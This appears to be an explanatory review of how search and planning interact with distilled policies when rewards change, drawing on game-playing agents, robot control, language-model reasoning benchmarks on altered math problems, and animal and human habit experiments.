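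They then tried Connect Four and a 4-by-4 version of Tic-Tac-Toe. To find positions that AlphaZero had overlooked, they made a trained agent play its least favoured move at every turn. In 100,000 games of each, they found endgame positions with large value errors, 52,768 in Connect Four and 10,241 in Tic-Tac-Toe. VISA-VIS reduced the average error in these positions by 45% in Connect Four and 55% in Tic-Tac-Toe.

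They also measured the disagreement between the networks. They converted the value network's estimate v for each move into a probability proportional to eᵛ, and compared these probabilities with those from the search. VISA-VIS reduced the disagreement by 56.5% in Connect Four and 76% in the larger Tic-Tac-Toe.

However, this measure can be high even when the policy and value network agree. Values lie between −1 and 1, so the move probabilities calculated from them are fairly similar even if the value network is perfect. If one move wins and four lose, the winning move gets only 65%, and a policy that correctly gives it 100% appears to disagree. This may explain why, in ordinary Tic-Tac-Toe, an AlphaZero agent that trained from random starting positions had almost no large value errors but scored worse on disagreement than the standard agent.

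### Distilling a planner for a walking robot

*Evaluating Model-Based Planning and Planner Amortization for Continuous Control* (Byravan, Hasenclever and colleagues, 2022) tested how well a policy network can replace a planner in continuous control, where an agent sets the forces in a body's joints. The experiments used a simulated "ant" with 8 degrees of freedom and a model of a small humanoid robot, the OP3, with 20. Each body had to walk forward, walk backward, or move into a series of target poses.

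Their planner samples sequences of actions from a *proposal*, which has much the same role as MuZero's prior. It simulates them, carries out the first action of the plan it selects, and plans again. The experimenters gave it the reward function directly, and its model predicts the body's physical state, such as joint positions.

On the target-pose tasks, agents that used the planner for half of their actions in training earned more reward. But when the experimenters switched off the planner, the policy network did only about as well as one trained without a planner. To distil the planner into a network without losing performance on these tasks, Byravan and colleagues had to add a training term that rewarded the network for copying the recorded actions, much like the imitation term in MuZero's loss. On the simpler walking tasks, the network matched the planner without this term.

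They also tested the planner with different proposals, giving it 2,000 samples and a horizon of 30 steps. A near-optimal score for the OP3 walking forward is about 480. With a perfect simulator, the correct reward and an uninformed random proposal, the robot scored 13 at best. A proposal that imitated the average behaviour of a successful agent raised the best score to 187 with the simulator and 338 with a learned model. The same proposal scored 277 without planning, so planning with the perfect simulator made the robot walk worse. This may be partly because these runs had no value network, so planning did not account for anything after 30 steps.

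A correct model and a correct reward may therefore not be enough for an agent to replan with a body this complex. The agent also needs a way to choose which actions to simulate, and a policy learned for another purpose may be a poor guide.

The transfer experiments come closer to testing a reward change. The body stays the same while the task and its reward change, and the planner has access to the new reward. Reusing a learned model made little difference, even on the same task. Reusing a proposal on the same task sped up learning. But a proposal learned on forward walking slowed learning and lowered the final score when reused for target poses, and so did a proposal learned on target poses when reused for backward walking. The harm was greatest for the OP3. Byravan and colleagues suggest that the forward-walking proposal was too narrow for the new task, and that the target-pose proposal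 was unlikely to produce backward walking.

Old behaviour can therefore hinder agents when the task changes. But the old proposal also harmed agents that never used a planner, so the experiment doesn't isolate its effect on the search. The agents could also relearn over many steps, which a devaluation test would not allow.

### Why an unnecessary search may still be useful

In the maze with the cheese and the cracker, a search can go from useless to essential. Suppose an AlphaZero-style agent always picks its top choice, and its policy network gives the left turn, towards the cheese, a probability of 0.96. While the cheese is worth 1, the agent turns left with or without the search, so an experiment that removed the search would show no effect.

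The experimenter now sets the cheese's value to 0 in the rules and leaves the networks unchanged. Each simulation from the junction reaches a dead end with a true score, so errors in the value network don't matter. With a PUCT constant of 1.25, the first 24 simulations go left and return 0. The 25th goes right and returns 0.5, and so do all the rest. After 100 simulations, the right turn has 76 visits and the left turn has 24, so the agent goes to the cracker, whereas without the search it would still turn left.

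With a budget of 20 simulations, the agent would never try the right turn and would go left even with the search. Removing the search under the old reward has no effect at either budget, so the experiment can't show whether an agent will replan.

He et al. suggest a similar explanation for the results of Hamrick et al.: the policy network may already have reached the best policy, leaving nothing for planning to improve. On three other tasks, the MuZero agents trained by He et al. did substantially better with planning than without it throughout training. How much search helps a trained agent therefore varies with the task and the training.

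A strong reliance on search also doesn't guarantee that an agent will respond to a new reward. In Go, MuZero relies on search but gets the value of winning from its value network. If winning stopped being rewarded and that network wasn't updated, MuZero would keep searching for ways to win.

A direct test would run each trained agent with and without its search under both the old and new rewards. Hamrick and colleagues made this comparison only under the old reward. Under the new reward, the search would have to improve the agent's choices without further training.

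### What a value-equivalent model can leave out

Even a search with enough simulations may fail if the model has lost information that the new reward depends on. MuZero's training aims for value equivalence, for which He and colleagues give a formal definition. It uses the *k-step Bellman update*, which is the return an agent expects if it follows a policy for k steps and then receives a value v for the state it has reached:

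E[r₁ + γr₂ + … + γᵏ⁻¹rₖ + γᵏv(sₖ)]

A model is value equivalent for a set of policies and a set of value functions if it predicts this quantity correctly for every pair of a policy and a value function from those sets. For very large k, the last term disappears, and the model only has to predict the true value of each policy. If it predicts this correctly for every policy that always takes the same action in the same state, planning with the model can find the best policy.

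This guarantee assumes that the rewards stay the same. Suppose the cheese in the maze is equally likely to be yellow or blue. The agent can see the colour from the start, and both colours give a reward of 1. A model that ignores colour still predicts the return of every sequence of actions perfectly.

Then blue cheese becomes worthless. The agent should now turn left when the cheese is yellow and right, to the cracker, when it is blue, which earns 0.75 on average (ignoring the discount). But its hidden states are the same for both colours, so the reward model can predict only one reward for the left turn. The most accurate single prediction is the average, 0.5, which is also the cracker's value, so the agent can't average more than 0.5 however long it searches.

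The colour is still visible on the screen, so the agent could learn to use it, but this would mean retraining the network that turns the screen into hidden states, not just changing the reward model.

An ordinary devaluation is less of a problem. If the cheese was worth 1 and the cracker 0.5, the model must already distinguish them to predict rewards correctly, so an experimenter can lower the predicted reward for the cheese. The model is more likely to have lost the necessary information if two outcomes used to be worth the same, or if the new reward depends on something that used to be irrelevant.

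The example shows what value equivalence allows, but no experiment has shown that MuZero loses information in this way. Its training doesn't actively remove details such as colour, and a large network may keep them. Hamrick and colleagues trained a version of MuZero to reconstruct its observations, which encourages the hidden states to keep more detail. The model became slightly more accurate, but the agent behaved much the same. Since the rewards were unchanged, the result doesn't show whether the extra detail would help after a devaluation.

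Byravan and colleagues' model avoids this problem for many rewards. It predicts the body's physical state, so the planner can apply any new reward computed from that state without retraining the model.

### MuZero's model is least accurate for unfamiliar behaviour

He and colleagues tested how close MuZero comes to value equivalence in practice. They trained 30 agents on Cart Pole, 30 on a version of Lunar Lander without randomness, and 20 on the Atari game Breakout. Training lasted 100,000, 1 million and 500,000 steps respectively, and they saved the networks at many points along the way. For a given sequence of h actions, they compared the real rewards u with the model's predictions r:

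error = | Σₖ γᵏuₜ₊ₖ − Σₖ γᵏrₜ₊ₖ |,  for k = 0, …, h − 1

The formula leaves out the value network, so it measures the errors of the model alone.

MuZero's models were accurate only over short sequences, even for the policy that had collected their training data, so they were not fully value equivalent for that policy. Their errors grew steadily up to the longest sequences tested, which were ten steps in Cart Pole and Lunar Lander and five in Breakout.

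He and colleagues next ranked every possible sequence of eight actions in Cart Pole, and of four in the other two environments, by how likely the agent was to take it. In all three environments, the model made larger errors for less likely sequences. The pattern seemed to become clearer with more training, possibly because the agents' behaviour became more predictable. Longer training might therefore make replanning harder, both by sharpening the prior and by leaving the model with little recent experience of actions the agent rarely takes. But He and colleagues warn that errors from different stages of training are hard to compare, because the agents visit different states.

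They also used the model from one stage of training to evaluate the same agent's policy from another stage. Each model was most accurate for the policy from its own stage. In Cart Pole and Lunar Lander, early models made large errors when evaluating later, better policies. The effect was weaker in Breakout, perhaps because five steps are too few for different policies to earn noticeably different rewards. If a model doesn't predict high rewards for a good policy, it won't help the search find that policy, however deep the search goes. A reward change creates a similar problem if the new best policy is one the agent has never followed.

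To see how these errors affect planning, He and colleagues replaced the value network's estimates with random play inside the model. They ran the search with the normal prior and with an equal prior for every action. The table shows the results with MuZero's learned model.

| Environment | Search with the normal prior | Search with equal priors |
|---|---|---|
| Cart Pole | Better than the policy network alone, given enough simulations | Some success, but far below the same search with a perfect model |
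| Lunar Lander | Better than the policy network alone, given enough simulations | Complete failure |
| Breakout | No better than the policy network alone | Complete failure |

With the learned model, adding simulations only slowly closed the gap between searches with and without the normal prior. The prior therefore does more than save time, since enough extra simulations should otherwise make up for its absence. In Cart Pole, He and colleagues confirmed that the prior kept the search closer to the agent's usual behaviour, where the model made smaller errors.

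Removing a stale prior could therefore make MuZero's choices worse, so a test that gives every action the same prior is harder to interpret. If MuZero still chooses badly, the cause may be a learned model that is inaccurate for unfamiliar actions rather than a stale value network. An experimenter could tell these apart by repeating the test with a perfect simulator in place of the learned model.

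Removing the prior can hurt performance even when the agent plans with a perfect simulator. Hamrick and colleagues replaced MuZero's tree search with a breadth-first search, which ignores the prior, tries every action at one depth before going deeper, and chooses the action with the highest estimated value. Performance collapsed with any amount of search, whether they used the learned model or the simulator. In Sokoban, five simulations are enough to try each of the five actions once, yet the agent did much worse than its policy network alone. This is probably because the value network, like the learned model, makes larger errors for actions the agent rarely takes. Tamassia and Böhmer's maze agent avoided much of this problem because its search could reach the real reward.

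### When search does harm despite an accurate model

Chang, Henaff and colleagues (2026), in *The Surprising Difficulty of Search in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, studied how search can fail when the model is not to blame. They begin with a chain of states in which one action leads forward and every other action leads to a dead end. Only the end of the chain gives a reward. A planner that samples m random sequences of n steps, with A actions to choose from at each step, finds a sequence that stays on the chain with probability

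1 − (1 − 1/Aⁿ)ᵐ

With 10 actions and 1,000 random samples, the chance of finding a particular action sequence is 63% for three steps but only one in ten million for ten steps. A better model can't help, because the planner's model is already perfect. An agent with a correct value function could avoid the problem by taking the best next step, but its value function may not be correct after a reward change.

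A planner guided by a stale policy can be even less likely to find the right sequence of actions than one that samples at random. If the policy gives each of the three necessary actions a probability of 1%, the chance of finding the sequence falls from 63% to 0.1%. Dropping the old policy would help a great deal here because the model and the values are correct. Whether an agent should ignore its old policy after a reward change therefore depends on how accurate its model and values are for unfamiliar actions.

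Chang and colleagues then compared two agents with similar networks. TD-MPC2 plans three steps ahead and uses a value function for everything after that. MR.Q learns a similar model but uses it only to help its networks represent the environment, and it chooses actions with its policy network. When the researchers gave MR.Q the same search as TD-MPC2, it did worse on nearly every task, although its model was about as accurate as TD-MPC2's.

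The contrast was especially clear on the task of making a simulated humanoid stand. The search's predicted returns were off by about 4 points for MR.Q and about 41 for TD-MPC2, yet the search lowered MR.Q's score by 757 points and raised TD-MPC2's by 234.

They trace the problem to the way the value function learns. The search chooses the actions during training, but the training target assumes that the policy network will choose the next one:

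Q(s,a) ≈ r + γQ(s′, π(s′))

If the policy network would choose a different action from the search, the target depends on the estimated value of an action the agent has rarely tried, and such estimates are often too high. Picking the action with the highest estimate adds to the error. Suppose ten actions are all worth 0.5, and each estimate has a random error with a standard deviation of 0.1. The highest of the ten estimates will average about 0.65.

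Adding search to MR.Q led it to overestimate values in nearly every environment where Chang and colleagues measured this. Computing the value targets with the search would remove the mismatch, but would take 256 searches per training update with their default settings. MuZero avoids part of the mismatch because its value targets include values from its own search. The collapse of breadth-first search suggests that MuZero still has large value errors for rare actions.

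The remedy is to estimate values pessimistically. Chang and colleagues' new agent, MRS.Q, trains ten value functions and uses the lowest estimate in both its training targets and its search. They tested it on more than 50 tasks. In the table, higher scores are better, but the Gym scores use a different scale from the rest.

| Group of tasks | MR.Q without search | MR.Q with search | MRS.Q |
|---|---|---|---|
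| Gym | 1.46 | 0.67 | 1.54 |
| DeepMind Control Suite | 0.84 | 0.65 | 0.81 |
| HumanoidBench without hands | 0.48 | 0.46 | 0.59 |
| HumanoidBench with hands | 0.31 | 0.38 | 0.58 |

Using two value functions instead of ten lowered MRS.Q's score by 0.63 on Gym and 0.40 on HumanoidBench with hands, so pessimism accounts for much of its success. On the DeepMind Control Suite, MRS.Q still did slightly worse than MR.Q without search.

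Other researchers have tried to fix the mismatch by training the policy network to stay close to the search's actions. MRS.Q beat three such agents on Gym and both sets of HumanoidBench tasks, though one of them, BMPC, had the best score of all on the DeepMind Control Suite. Chang and colleagues suggest that imitation falls short because the search's choices change too quickly during training. Byravan and colleagues' success with imitation doesn't contradict this, because they measured whether a network could match its planner, not whether imitation made the value estimates more accurate.

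Chang and colleagues did not change the reward, and their remedy could backfire if the reward did change. All ten value functions would have been trained on the old rewards. Their estimates would probably be similar for the squares near the cheese, which the agent visited often, so even the lowest would be close to 1. The estimates would vary more for the squares near the cracker, where the agent rarely went, and the lowest could be well below the true value of 0.5. Pessimism about unfamiliar actions would then make the agent more likely to go for the cheese, which would now be worthless.

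## Networks that receive the goal as an input

A policy network that receives the current goal along with the state can respond to a new goal even when its weights are frozen. Researchers call such a network a *goal-conditioned policy* and write it π(a|s,g), where g is the goal. In expert iteration, the search would plan for g, and the network would imitate the visit counts for that goal:

−Σₐ [n(s,a,g) / n(s,g)] · log π(a|s,g)

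Each set of counts now comes with the goal that produced it, so the network can learn how the best choice depends on the goal, even though the formula still contains no reward.

### One point can turn a win into a loss

The board game Go is an unusually clear example. Two players take turns placing stones to surround territory. Black moves first, which is an advantage, so White receives extra points called *komi*. *Multi-Labelled Value Networks for Computer Go* (Wu, Wu and colleagues, 2017) gives the usual values as 7.5 points under Chinese rules and 6.5 under Japanese rules. Black wins if its lead on the board exceeds the komi.

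Changing the komi is a small-scale form of outcome devaluation, because it changes which final positions count as wins but leaves the stones and the legal moves the same. If the komi rises from 6.5 to 7.5, a seven-point lead for Black turns from a win into a loss.

A value network trained at a single komi misjudges such positions. Suppose it trained at 7.5 and now plays at 6.5, and Black has one move that leads to winning by seven points on the board and another that leads by five. Both leads lose at 7.5, so the network gives both moves a winning chance near zero, although the seven-point lead now wins. Running more simulations produces the same estimates unless they reach the end of the game.

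Wu (2019) points out in *Accelerating Self-Play Learning in Go* that if all values are equal, PUCT distributes its simulations roughly in proportion to the prior. So when a value network fails to distinguish between two moves, the old policy has more influence through the prior.

Wu and colleagues note that the one-point difference in komi mattered in a World Go Championship game that the program DeepZenGo lost to Mi Yuting, one of the world's best players. But such games are rare. Among the human games they collected, only 0.78% of those played at 6.5 komi ended with Black half a point ahead, a result that a komi of 7.5 would have reversed. Among games played at 0.5 komi, the share was 5.33%.

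To fix this, they used a value network with 41 outputs, one for each komi from −12.5 to 27.5. A finished game with a known score provides a training label for every output. On the empty board, the network gave Black a winning chance of about 50% at 7.5 komi and 63% at 0.5.

To measure the benefit, they took 2,630 human games that Black had won by half a point at 6.5 komi and went back ten moves. Two versions of their program played on from there, each taking both colours. One used the network's output for 6.5 komi, the correct value, and the other used its output for 7.5. The 6.5 version won 51.5% of the games, with a margin of error of 1.2 percentage points.

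The problem is probably worse for AlphaZero than this small advantage suggests. Wu and colleagues' program also used *rollouts*, fast simulated games played to the end. Rollouts can distinguish a winning move from a losing one even when the value network rates both at zero. AlphaZero has no rollouts, so it lacks this check unless its search reaches the end of the game.

Values for many goals also helped in handicap games, where the weaker player starts with extra stones. When a program is far behind, its estimated winning chance is almost the same for every move, because all of them probably lose. Wu and colleagues therefore adjusted the komi their program assumed, to keep its estimated winning chance between 45% and 55%. Against an early version of the same program, this raised its win rate from 30.4% to 41.6% with three handicap stones and from 10.8% to 18.4% with four. With an ordinary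 single-komi value network, the same method won only 30.8% and 10.4% of games. Each figure comes from 250 games, so the exact gains are uncertain.

### SAI knows what each komi is worth, but its policy doesn't

The program SAI replaces the 41 outputs with a curve. In *SAI, a Sensible Artificial Intelligence that plays Go*, Morandin, Amato and colleagues (2018) had the value network output two numbers for each position. The first, α, is the expected lead in points of the player about to move. The second, β, expresses how certain that lead is. The winning chance is

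1 / (1 + exp[−β(α + k)])

where k is the komi, counted as positive for White and negative for Black. Suppose Black is to move with an expected lead of 5 points, and β is 1. Black's winning chance is 8% at a komi of 7.5 and 82% at a komi of 3.5. The program gets both figures from one evaluation of the network, because α and β don't depend on the komi.

Learning two numbers is hard when each game shows only who won at one komi. SAI's training therefore sometimes returns to a position from a finished game, sets a new komi that makes the position look even, and plays on from there. This gives the network balanced games at a wide range of komi.

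SAI's policy network does not receive the komi as an input. Morandin and colleagues thought that including it might help the policy adapt, but they left it out because the network could then learn many wrong combinations of α and β that still gave the right winning chance at the given komi. SAI's prior is therefore the same at every komi, and any adjustment has to come from the search.

In a later paper, also titled *SAI*, Morandin, Amato and colleagues (2019) trained the program on a 9-by-9 board. They then made three strong networks play at an increasing disadvantage, with 1,000 simulations per move. The table shows how often the strong networks won.

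| Points of disadvantage | Against itself | Against a weaker network | Against a much weaker network | Against the weakest network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 49.0% | 72.0% | 81.3% | 97.0% |
| 2 | 22.8% | 52.5% | 84.0% | 93.8% |
| 4 | 14.7% | 23.6% | 73.8% | 83.9% |
| 6 | 6.2% | 8.3% | 50.6% | 64.4% |
| 8 | 2.3% | 2.1% | 5.6% | 16.4% |

SAI still played well when it had to win by several extra points. But the experiment didn't include a program trained at a single komi for comparison, so the table doesn't show how much of this came from the winning-chance curve and how much from SAI being the stronger player.

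Two games against Oh Chimin, a Korean amateur of professional strength, provide some more direct evidence of adaptation. Oh played the same opening in both, but the komi was 3.5 in the first game and 1.5 in the second. SAI chose a different move at move 16, although the position was the same. Morandin and colleagues take this as evidence that SAI's evaluations depend on the komi. However, this is only one pair of games, and a search can also vary from run to run.

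A third experiment comes close to the missing test, in which the reward changes while the networks stay frozen. Morandin and colleagues changed what the search maximised, without retraining anything. In the most extreme version, the search evaluated positions as if the komi made the current game exactly even. Every point matters in an even game, so this change should lead the program to win by as much as possible.

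With the new aim, SAI's average winning margin as White against the weakest network rose from 7.5 points to about 31, while its share of wins fell from 97% to 81%. Against an equal opponent, its share of wins as Black fell from 30% to 0.5%.

A search can therefore redirect a program whose policy network is not given the new aim. But SAI's value network had already learned to estimate winning chances at many komi, and the new aim only combined those estimates differently. The network would have had no estimates for an aim such as capturing as many stones as possible, regardless of territory.

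### KataGo's policy receives the komi too

KataGo, Wu's program, gives its network the komi and some of the rules as inputs. Besides the board, the network receives ten numbers. One is the komi divided by 15, from the point of view of the player to move. Others indicate which rules apply to repeated positions and whether players may capture their own stones. These numbers enter the part of the network that the policy and value outputs share, so both can respond to a new komi.

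KataGo varies these inputs during training. It draws the komi from a bell curve with a mean of 7 and a standard deviation of 1, cut off at three standard deviations, instead of always using 7.5. In 5% of cases the standard deviation is 10, so the network is also trained on very unusual komi. About 96% of the draws therefore fall between 4 and 10. KataGo also adjusts the komi to make some games with handicaps or odd openings fair, which adds more variety.

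KataGo became very strong despite training with varied komi and rules. It won 239 of 400 games against ELF OpenGo, Facebook's reproduction of AlphaZero for Go, after training with about a fiftieth of the computation. Wu attributes most of this efficiency to other changes, and thinks the varied komi and rules had little effect on strength either way.

But Wu's strength tests all used a komi of 7.5, so they don't show how well KataGo plays at other values, or whether its policy network picks better moves for a new komi when the search is off. The design makes such a response possible, and testing for it would take little compute.

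KataGo also has a part of its goal that the network can't see. Its search maximises the chance of winning plus a smaller bonus for the margin:

sign(x) + c · (2/π) · arctan[(x − x₀) / b]

Here x is the final lead, x₀ is the lead the network predicts at the start of the search, and b is the width of the board. The weight c was 0.5 early in training and 0.4 later, and the network doesn't receive it as an input. If someone set c to 0 in the finished program, the margin would no longer affect the search, but the policy network would give the same move probabilities as before. So the same policy network can respond to one change in reward but not to another.

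### A network may learn to ignore its goal

Receiving the goal as an input doesn't guarantee that a policy network uses it. In the maze with the cheese and the cracker, suppose the network receives the cheese's value, which varies between 0.6 and 1 during training. The cracker is always worth 0.5, so the search always chooses left, and the network can imitate it perfectly while ignoring the new input. If an experimenter then sets the cheese's value to 0, nothing in the network's training has taught it to turn right.

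If the cheese's value varies between 0 and 1 in training, the search turns right whenever the value is below 0.5, so the network has to use the input to imitate the search. The training goals must therefore differ enough to require different actions.

The same problem could affect KataGo. In many positions the best move is probably the same at every komi from 4 to 10, so using the komi wouldn't improve the network's choice of move. A test should concentrate on positions where the best move changes with the komi.

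### Language models that solve the familiar problem

Language models receive their goal in the prompt. When developers use expert iteration to teach reasoning, the model writes many solutions to a problem, a checker selects those with the right answer, and further training makes the model more likely to write solutions like them. Reinforcement learning can instead reward correct answers directly. Both methods turn the model into a policy whose actions are pieces of text.

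Such a model produces each word of its written reasoning from the policy that training shaped. Unlike a tree search, it has no simulator to supply the true result of a step and no visit counts to shift effort from bad branches to better ones. The model can notice and correct a mistake, but writing more does not guarantee that it will move away from its first idea. A PUCT search, by contrast, will try a neglected action if it runs enough simulations.

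*MATH-Perturb* (Huang, Guo and colleagues, 2025) tests whether models follow the problem as written. It uses altered versions of 279 of the hardest problems in MATH, a collection of competition problems. Twelve doctoral students wrote two new versions of each problem. The simple version has a different answer but can be solved by the same method. The hard version looks almost the same as the original, but the original method no longer works. The table shows the accuracy of four of the 18 models tested.

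| Model | Original problems | Simple changes | Hard changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| o1-mini | 94.3% | 95.0% | 78.5% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking | 92.5% | 91.0% | 78.1% |
| GPT-4o | 67.0% | 62.0% | 39.4% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 64.5% | 58.4% | 38.7% |

All 18 models did worse on the hard versions, but these also require more difficult mathematics, so the drop alone doesn't show that the models were repeating old solutions. Huang and colleagues therefore looked at problems that a model had solved in an easier version but not in the hard one. They checked 20 errors by hand and estimated that memorised methods or assumptions caused 40% of such errors for o1-mini and 25% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, though these shares are rough because the sample was so small.

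In one example, the goal changes from finding all whole numbers that satisfy an equation to finding the smallest one that satisfies a similar equation. The correct answer is 10, which o1-mini gave in 15 of 20 attempts. In the other five, it listed every solution, 10 and 13, as the original problem required.

Huang and colleagues also showed models the original problem and its solution before the altered version. For the large commercial models, this fixed between 24% and 40% of the earlier errors on hard versions. It also made many previously correct answers wrong, and most models gained less than 5 percentage points overall.

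Jang, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning Model is Stubborn*, tried to distinguish failing to notice a change from noticing it and then ignoring it. Their test set contains 84 mathematics problems with an added condition and 80 altered versions of famous puzzles. In one altered version of a well-known rabbit-breeding problem, the rabbits are permanently infertile, so their number never changes. A reasoning model reinterpreted this as "temporarily infertile" and calculated the usual growing population.

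Jang and colleagues compared Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, an ordinary model, with QwQ-32B, which was trained to reason at length. They took the mathematics problems from MATH and from AIME, an American mathematics competition. For these problems, another language model read the first 15 paragraphs of each answer and judged whether the model being tested had understood the new condition.

| Measure | Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, AIME | QwQ-32B, AIME | Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, MATH | QwQ-32B, MATH |
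|---|---|---|---|---|
| Understood the condition | 75.6% | 81.8% | 70.4% | 71.4% |
| Gave the correct answer | 45.8% | 42.5% | 40.9% | 34.8% |
| Gave the correct answer after understanding the condition | 59.1% | 49.2% | 56.0% | 47.6% |

The reasoning model interpreted the condition correctly at least as often but then used it less successfully, like a rat that refuses the food but keeps pressing the lever. The difference is uncertain because the margins of error, which are between 4 and 8 points, overlap in every comparison. An answer can also be wrong for reasons unrelated to the familiar problem.

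Jang and colleagues therefore checked whether the content of each paragraph was closer to the solution of the original problem or to that of the altered one. Accuracy hardly changed while fewer than about 40% of a text's paragraphs were closer to the original solution, and fell sharply above that. In wrong answers from reasoning models, this share grew as the text went on. More reasoning seems to have brought these models closer to the original solution, although this correlation can't establish what caused the errors.

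The more recent *DERELAB* (2026) tests whether models revise an answer during a conversation. New information sometimes reverses the correct conclusion, much as learning that a bird is a penguin reverses the conclusion that it can fly. On problems with general rules and exceptions, GPT-5.1 kept its first answer in 43% of the cases where it should have changed it, Qwen3-32B in 48%, and GPT-5-mini in only 2%. On problems about properties that things inherit from their category, GPT-5.1's rate fell to 5%. This rate thus varies greatly between related models and between tasks. These problems change the facts rather than the aim, so they are further from devaluation than the altered mathematics problems.

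These results don't isolate distillation as the cause, because the models also differ in their data, size and other training. A model could also learn a familiar solution from ordinary text before any training on reasoning began. Even the two Qwen models differ in more than the imitation of successful solutions. A cleaner experiment would be to train only some copies of one model on their own successful solutions to a family of problems, then test all the copies on versions that ask for something different. The models in the two mathematics studies are also old, so their error rates are weak evidence about the best current systems.

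### How to tell interpolation from replanning

A goal-conditioned policy can respond correctly to a new instruction without replanning. If it trained at komi of 6 and 7, it can probably handle 6.5 by *interpolation*, filling in an answer between cases from training. In the maze, a table with two entries, left for cheese and right for cracker, would pass a test that switches between those goals. Replanning would mean working out what to do for a goal that training never covered.

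To separate them, an experimenter could train a Go program like KataGo on a small board with komi from 4 to 10, leaving out 6.5. The trained program would then face three tests:

- a komi of 6.5, which lies between goals it knows
- a komi of 25, which lies far outside the trained range
- a new rule under which the player with less territory wins, which no komi can express.

The test should use positions where changing the komi from its trained value changes the best move, since otherwise a program could succeed by playing as it always did. The experimenter would run the policy network alone, then the full program with several simulation budgets and the correct scoring rule.

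If the network only interpolates, it should play well without search at a komi of 6.5 and become unreliable at 25. Under the reversed rule, it should still play to surround territory, because its input doesn't indicate the change. If the search replans, the program's moves should improve as the search budget grows, even under the reversed rule. The value network would still give higher values to positions with more territory, so the board should be small enough that many simulations reach the end of the game.

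A failure at 25 could also mean that the network didn't process the input correctly. The experimenter can test this with the network's value output, much like the comprehension check that Jang and colleagues used. If the estimated winning chance for Black falls as it should but the policy keeps choosing the old move, the new goal has changed the network's value estimate but not its choice of move. If the search fails too, the experimenter should repeat it without the networks, as Pettet and colleagues did, to see whether their outputs caused the failure.

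Success on goals far outside the trained range would be harder to interpret, because the network may have learned a general rule that happens to cover the new goal, or its layers may carry out something like planning. A simple general rule would be a less likely explanation if the network also succeeded on goals that require sequences of moves useful for none of the trained goals.

Language models allow a similar comparison. Huang and colleagues didn't let their models run code, because a short program can solve many of the altered problems by trying every possibility. Such a program follows the condition as written, whatever solution the model knows from training. An experimenter could leave one kind of aim, such as "find the smallest", out of a model's reasoning training, check that the model can restate that aim correctly, and then compare its written answers with those it gives when it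 can run such a program. If the model solves the problem only with the code, it understood the new aim well enough to set up a search for it, but its written reasoning did not replace that search.

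## Evidence on longer training in animals, people and artificial agents

If a distilled policy works like a habit, an agent with long training should be slower to stop pursuing an outcome that has lost its value than one that has just learned the task. Psychologists have tested this idea in animals and people for more than forty years. Long training often makes rats insensitive to devaluation, but most attempts to show the same effect in people have failed. None of the machine experiments described so far trained copies of one agent for different lengths of time and then changed the reward.

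### Rats with one lever and rats with a choice

The expectation that longer training makes behavior less sensitive to changes in reward goes back to Adams (1982), *Variations in the Sensitivity of Instrumental Responding to Reinforcer Devaluation*. Adams trained rats to press a lever for food, giving some about 100 rewarded presses and others about 500. Adams then made the food aversive to some of the rats in each group and tested all the rats without food. The aversion reduced pressing in the rats with 100 rewarded presses but made little difference in those with 500.

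Later experiments showed that the result depends on how rats earn their food. On a *ratio schedule*, food depends on the number of presses, so a rat that presses twice as fast earns twice as much. On an *interval schedule*, food becomes available only after some time has passed, so pressing faster earns little extra. Garr, Padovan-Hernandez and colleagues (2021) found in *Maintained goal-directed control with overtraining on ratio schedules* that rats on ratio schedules stayed goal-directed despite long training, and that their sensitivity to the outcome appeared to grow.

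Having a choice of responses also matters. *Shifting the Balance Between Goals and Habits* (De Wit, Kindt and colleagues, 2018) cites earlier work in which rats trained with a choice between two responses remained goal-directed even after extensive training. An agent in a maze or a board game nearly always has several moves to choose from, so its situation is closer to theirs than to that of a rat with a single lever.

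### Five attempts to give people a habit

*A specific role for posterior dorsolateral striatum in human habit learning* (Tricomi, Balleine and O'Doherty, 2009) first reported the effect in people. Abstract pictures indicated which key would earn M&Ms and which would earn corn chips. Sixteen people trained for one day and 15 trained for three. Everyone then ate one of the snacks until it was no longer pleasant. In a test without rewards, the one-day group pressed less for that snack, while the three-day group kept pressing for it.

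De Wit and colleagues tried to produce a similar effect in five experiments. In the first two, people pressed foot pedals to avoid electric shocks or loud noises, and the experimenters then disconnected one electrode or removed one earpiece. In the third, people earned coins, some of which later lost their value. The last two repeated Tricomi and colleagues' experiment in New York and Amsterdam.

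The table includes the *Bayes factor*, which compares how well two explanations fit the data. Here a value above 1 favours the explanation that training length made no difference to devaluation, and a value above 3 counts as moderate evidence for it.

| Experiment | People | Training compared | Bayes factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Avoiding shocks | 36 and 38 | 2 or 33 trials per signal | 1.77 |
| Avoiding noise | 24 in each of three groups | 4, 48 or 96 trials per signal | 0.71 |
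| Earning coins | 43, each with both amounts | 32 or 160 trials per signal | 4.04 |
| Earning snacks, New York | 33 and 31 | One or three days (on average 1,897 or 8,642 presses) | 3.96 |
| Earning snacks, Amsterdam | 24 and 27 | One or three days (on average 2,105 or 11,407 presses) | 3.71 |

The experiment with loud noises came closest to a positive result. After the devaluation, people given 48 trials per signal differed from those given 4 in how selectively they responded. But people given 96 trials did not differ from those given 4, although they should have shown the strongest habit if habits grow with practice.

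The people in these experiments could respond to a devaluation. In the shock experiment, they reduced their responses by 74% on average when the electrode had been disconnected, and by only 2% when it was still attached. In the snack experiments, people kept pressing quite often for food they had just eaten their fill of, but longer training did not make them do so more often.

De Wit and colleagues found two differences between the studies that might explain why they could not reproduce the original result. Tricomi and colleagues' participants lay in a noisy brain scanner, and the stress may have encouraged habits. They were also told only on the first day that they did not have to keep pressing if they no longer wanted the food, whereas participants in the replications were told this every day. One of the original groups was tested on that first day and the other two days later, so the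 apparent effect of training could have come from forgetting the instructions.

Other tests have also failed to show that longer training makes people's behavior more habitual. *Enhanced Avoidance Habits in Relation to History of Early-Life Stress* found that five times as many training trials did not make people's avoidance more habitual, though all the training took place in one session. *The degraded contingency test fails to detect habit induction in humans* weakened the link between an action and its outcome instead of making the outcome less valuable, and it also found no evidence of habits after three days of training.

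### Did the food really lose its value?

Pool and colleagues (2022) repeated the snack experiment in several laboratories in *Determining the Effects of Training Duration on the Behavioral Expression of Habitual Control in Humans*. In their preregistered analysis, people reduced their pressing for the devalued snack by a similar amount after short and long training, according to *The evaluation of devaluation* (Vázquez-Millán, Martínez-López and colleagues, 2026).

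In a further, unplanned analysis, Pool and colleagues found that most people in both groups had hardly adjusted their behaviour. They suggested that one day of training on the task is enough to create habits, so further training would add little.

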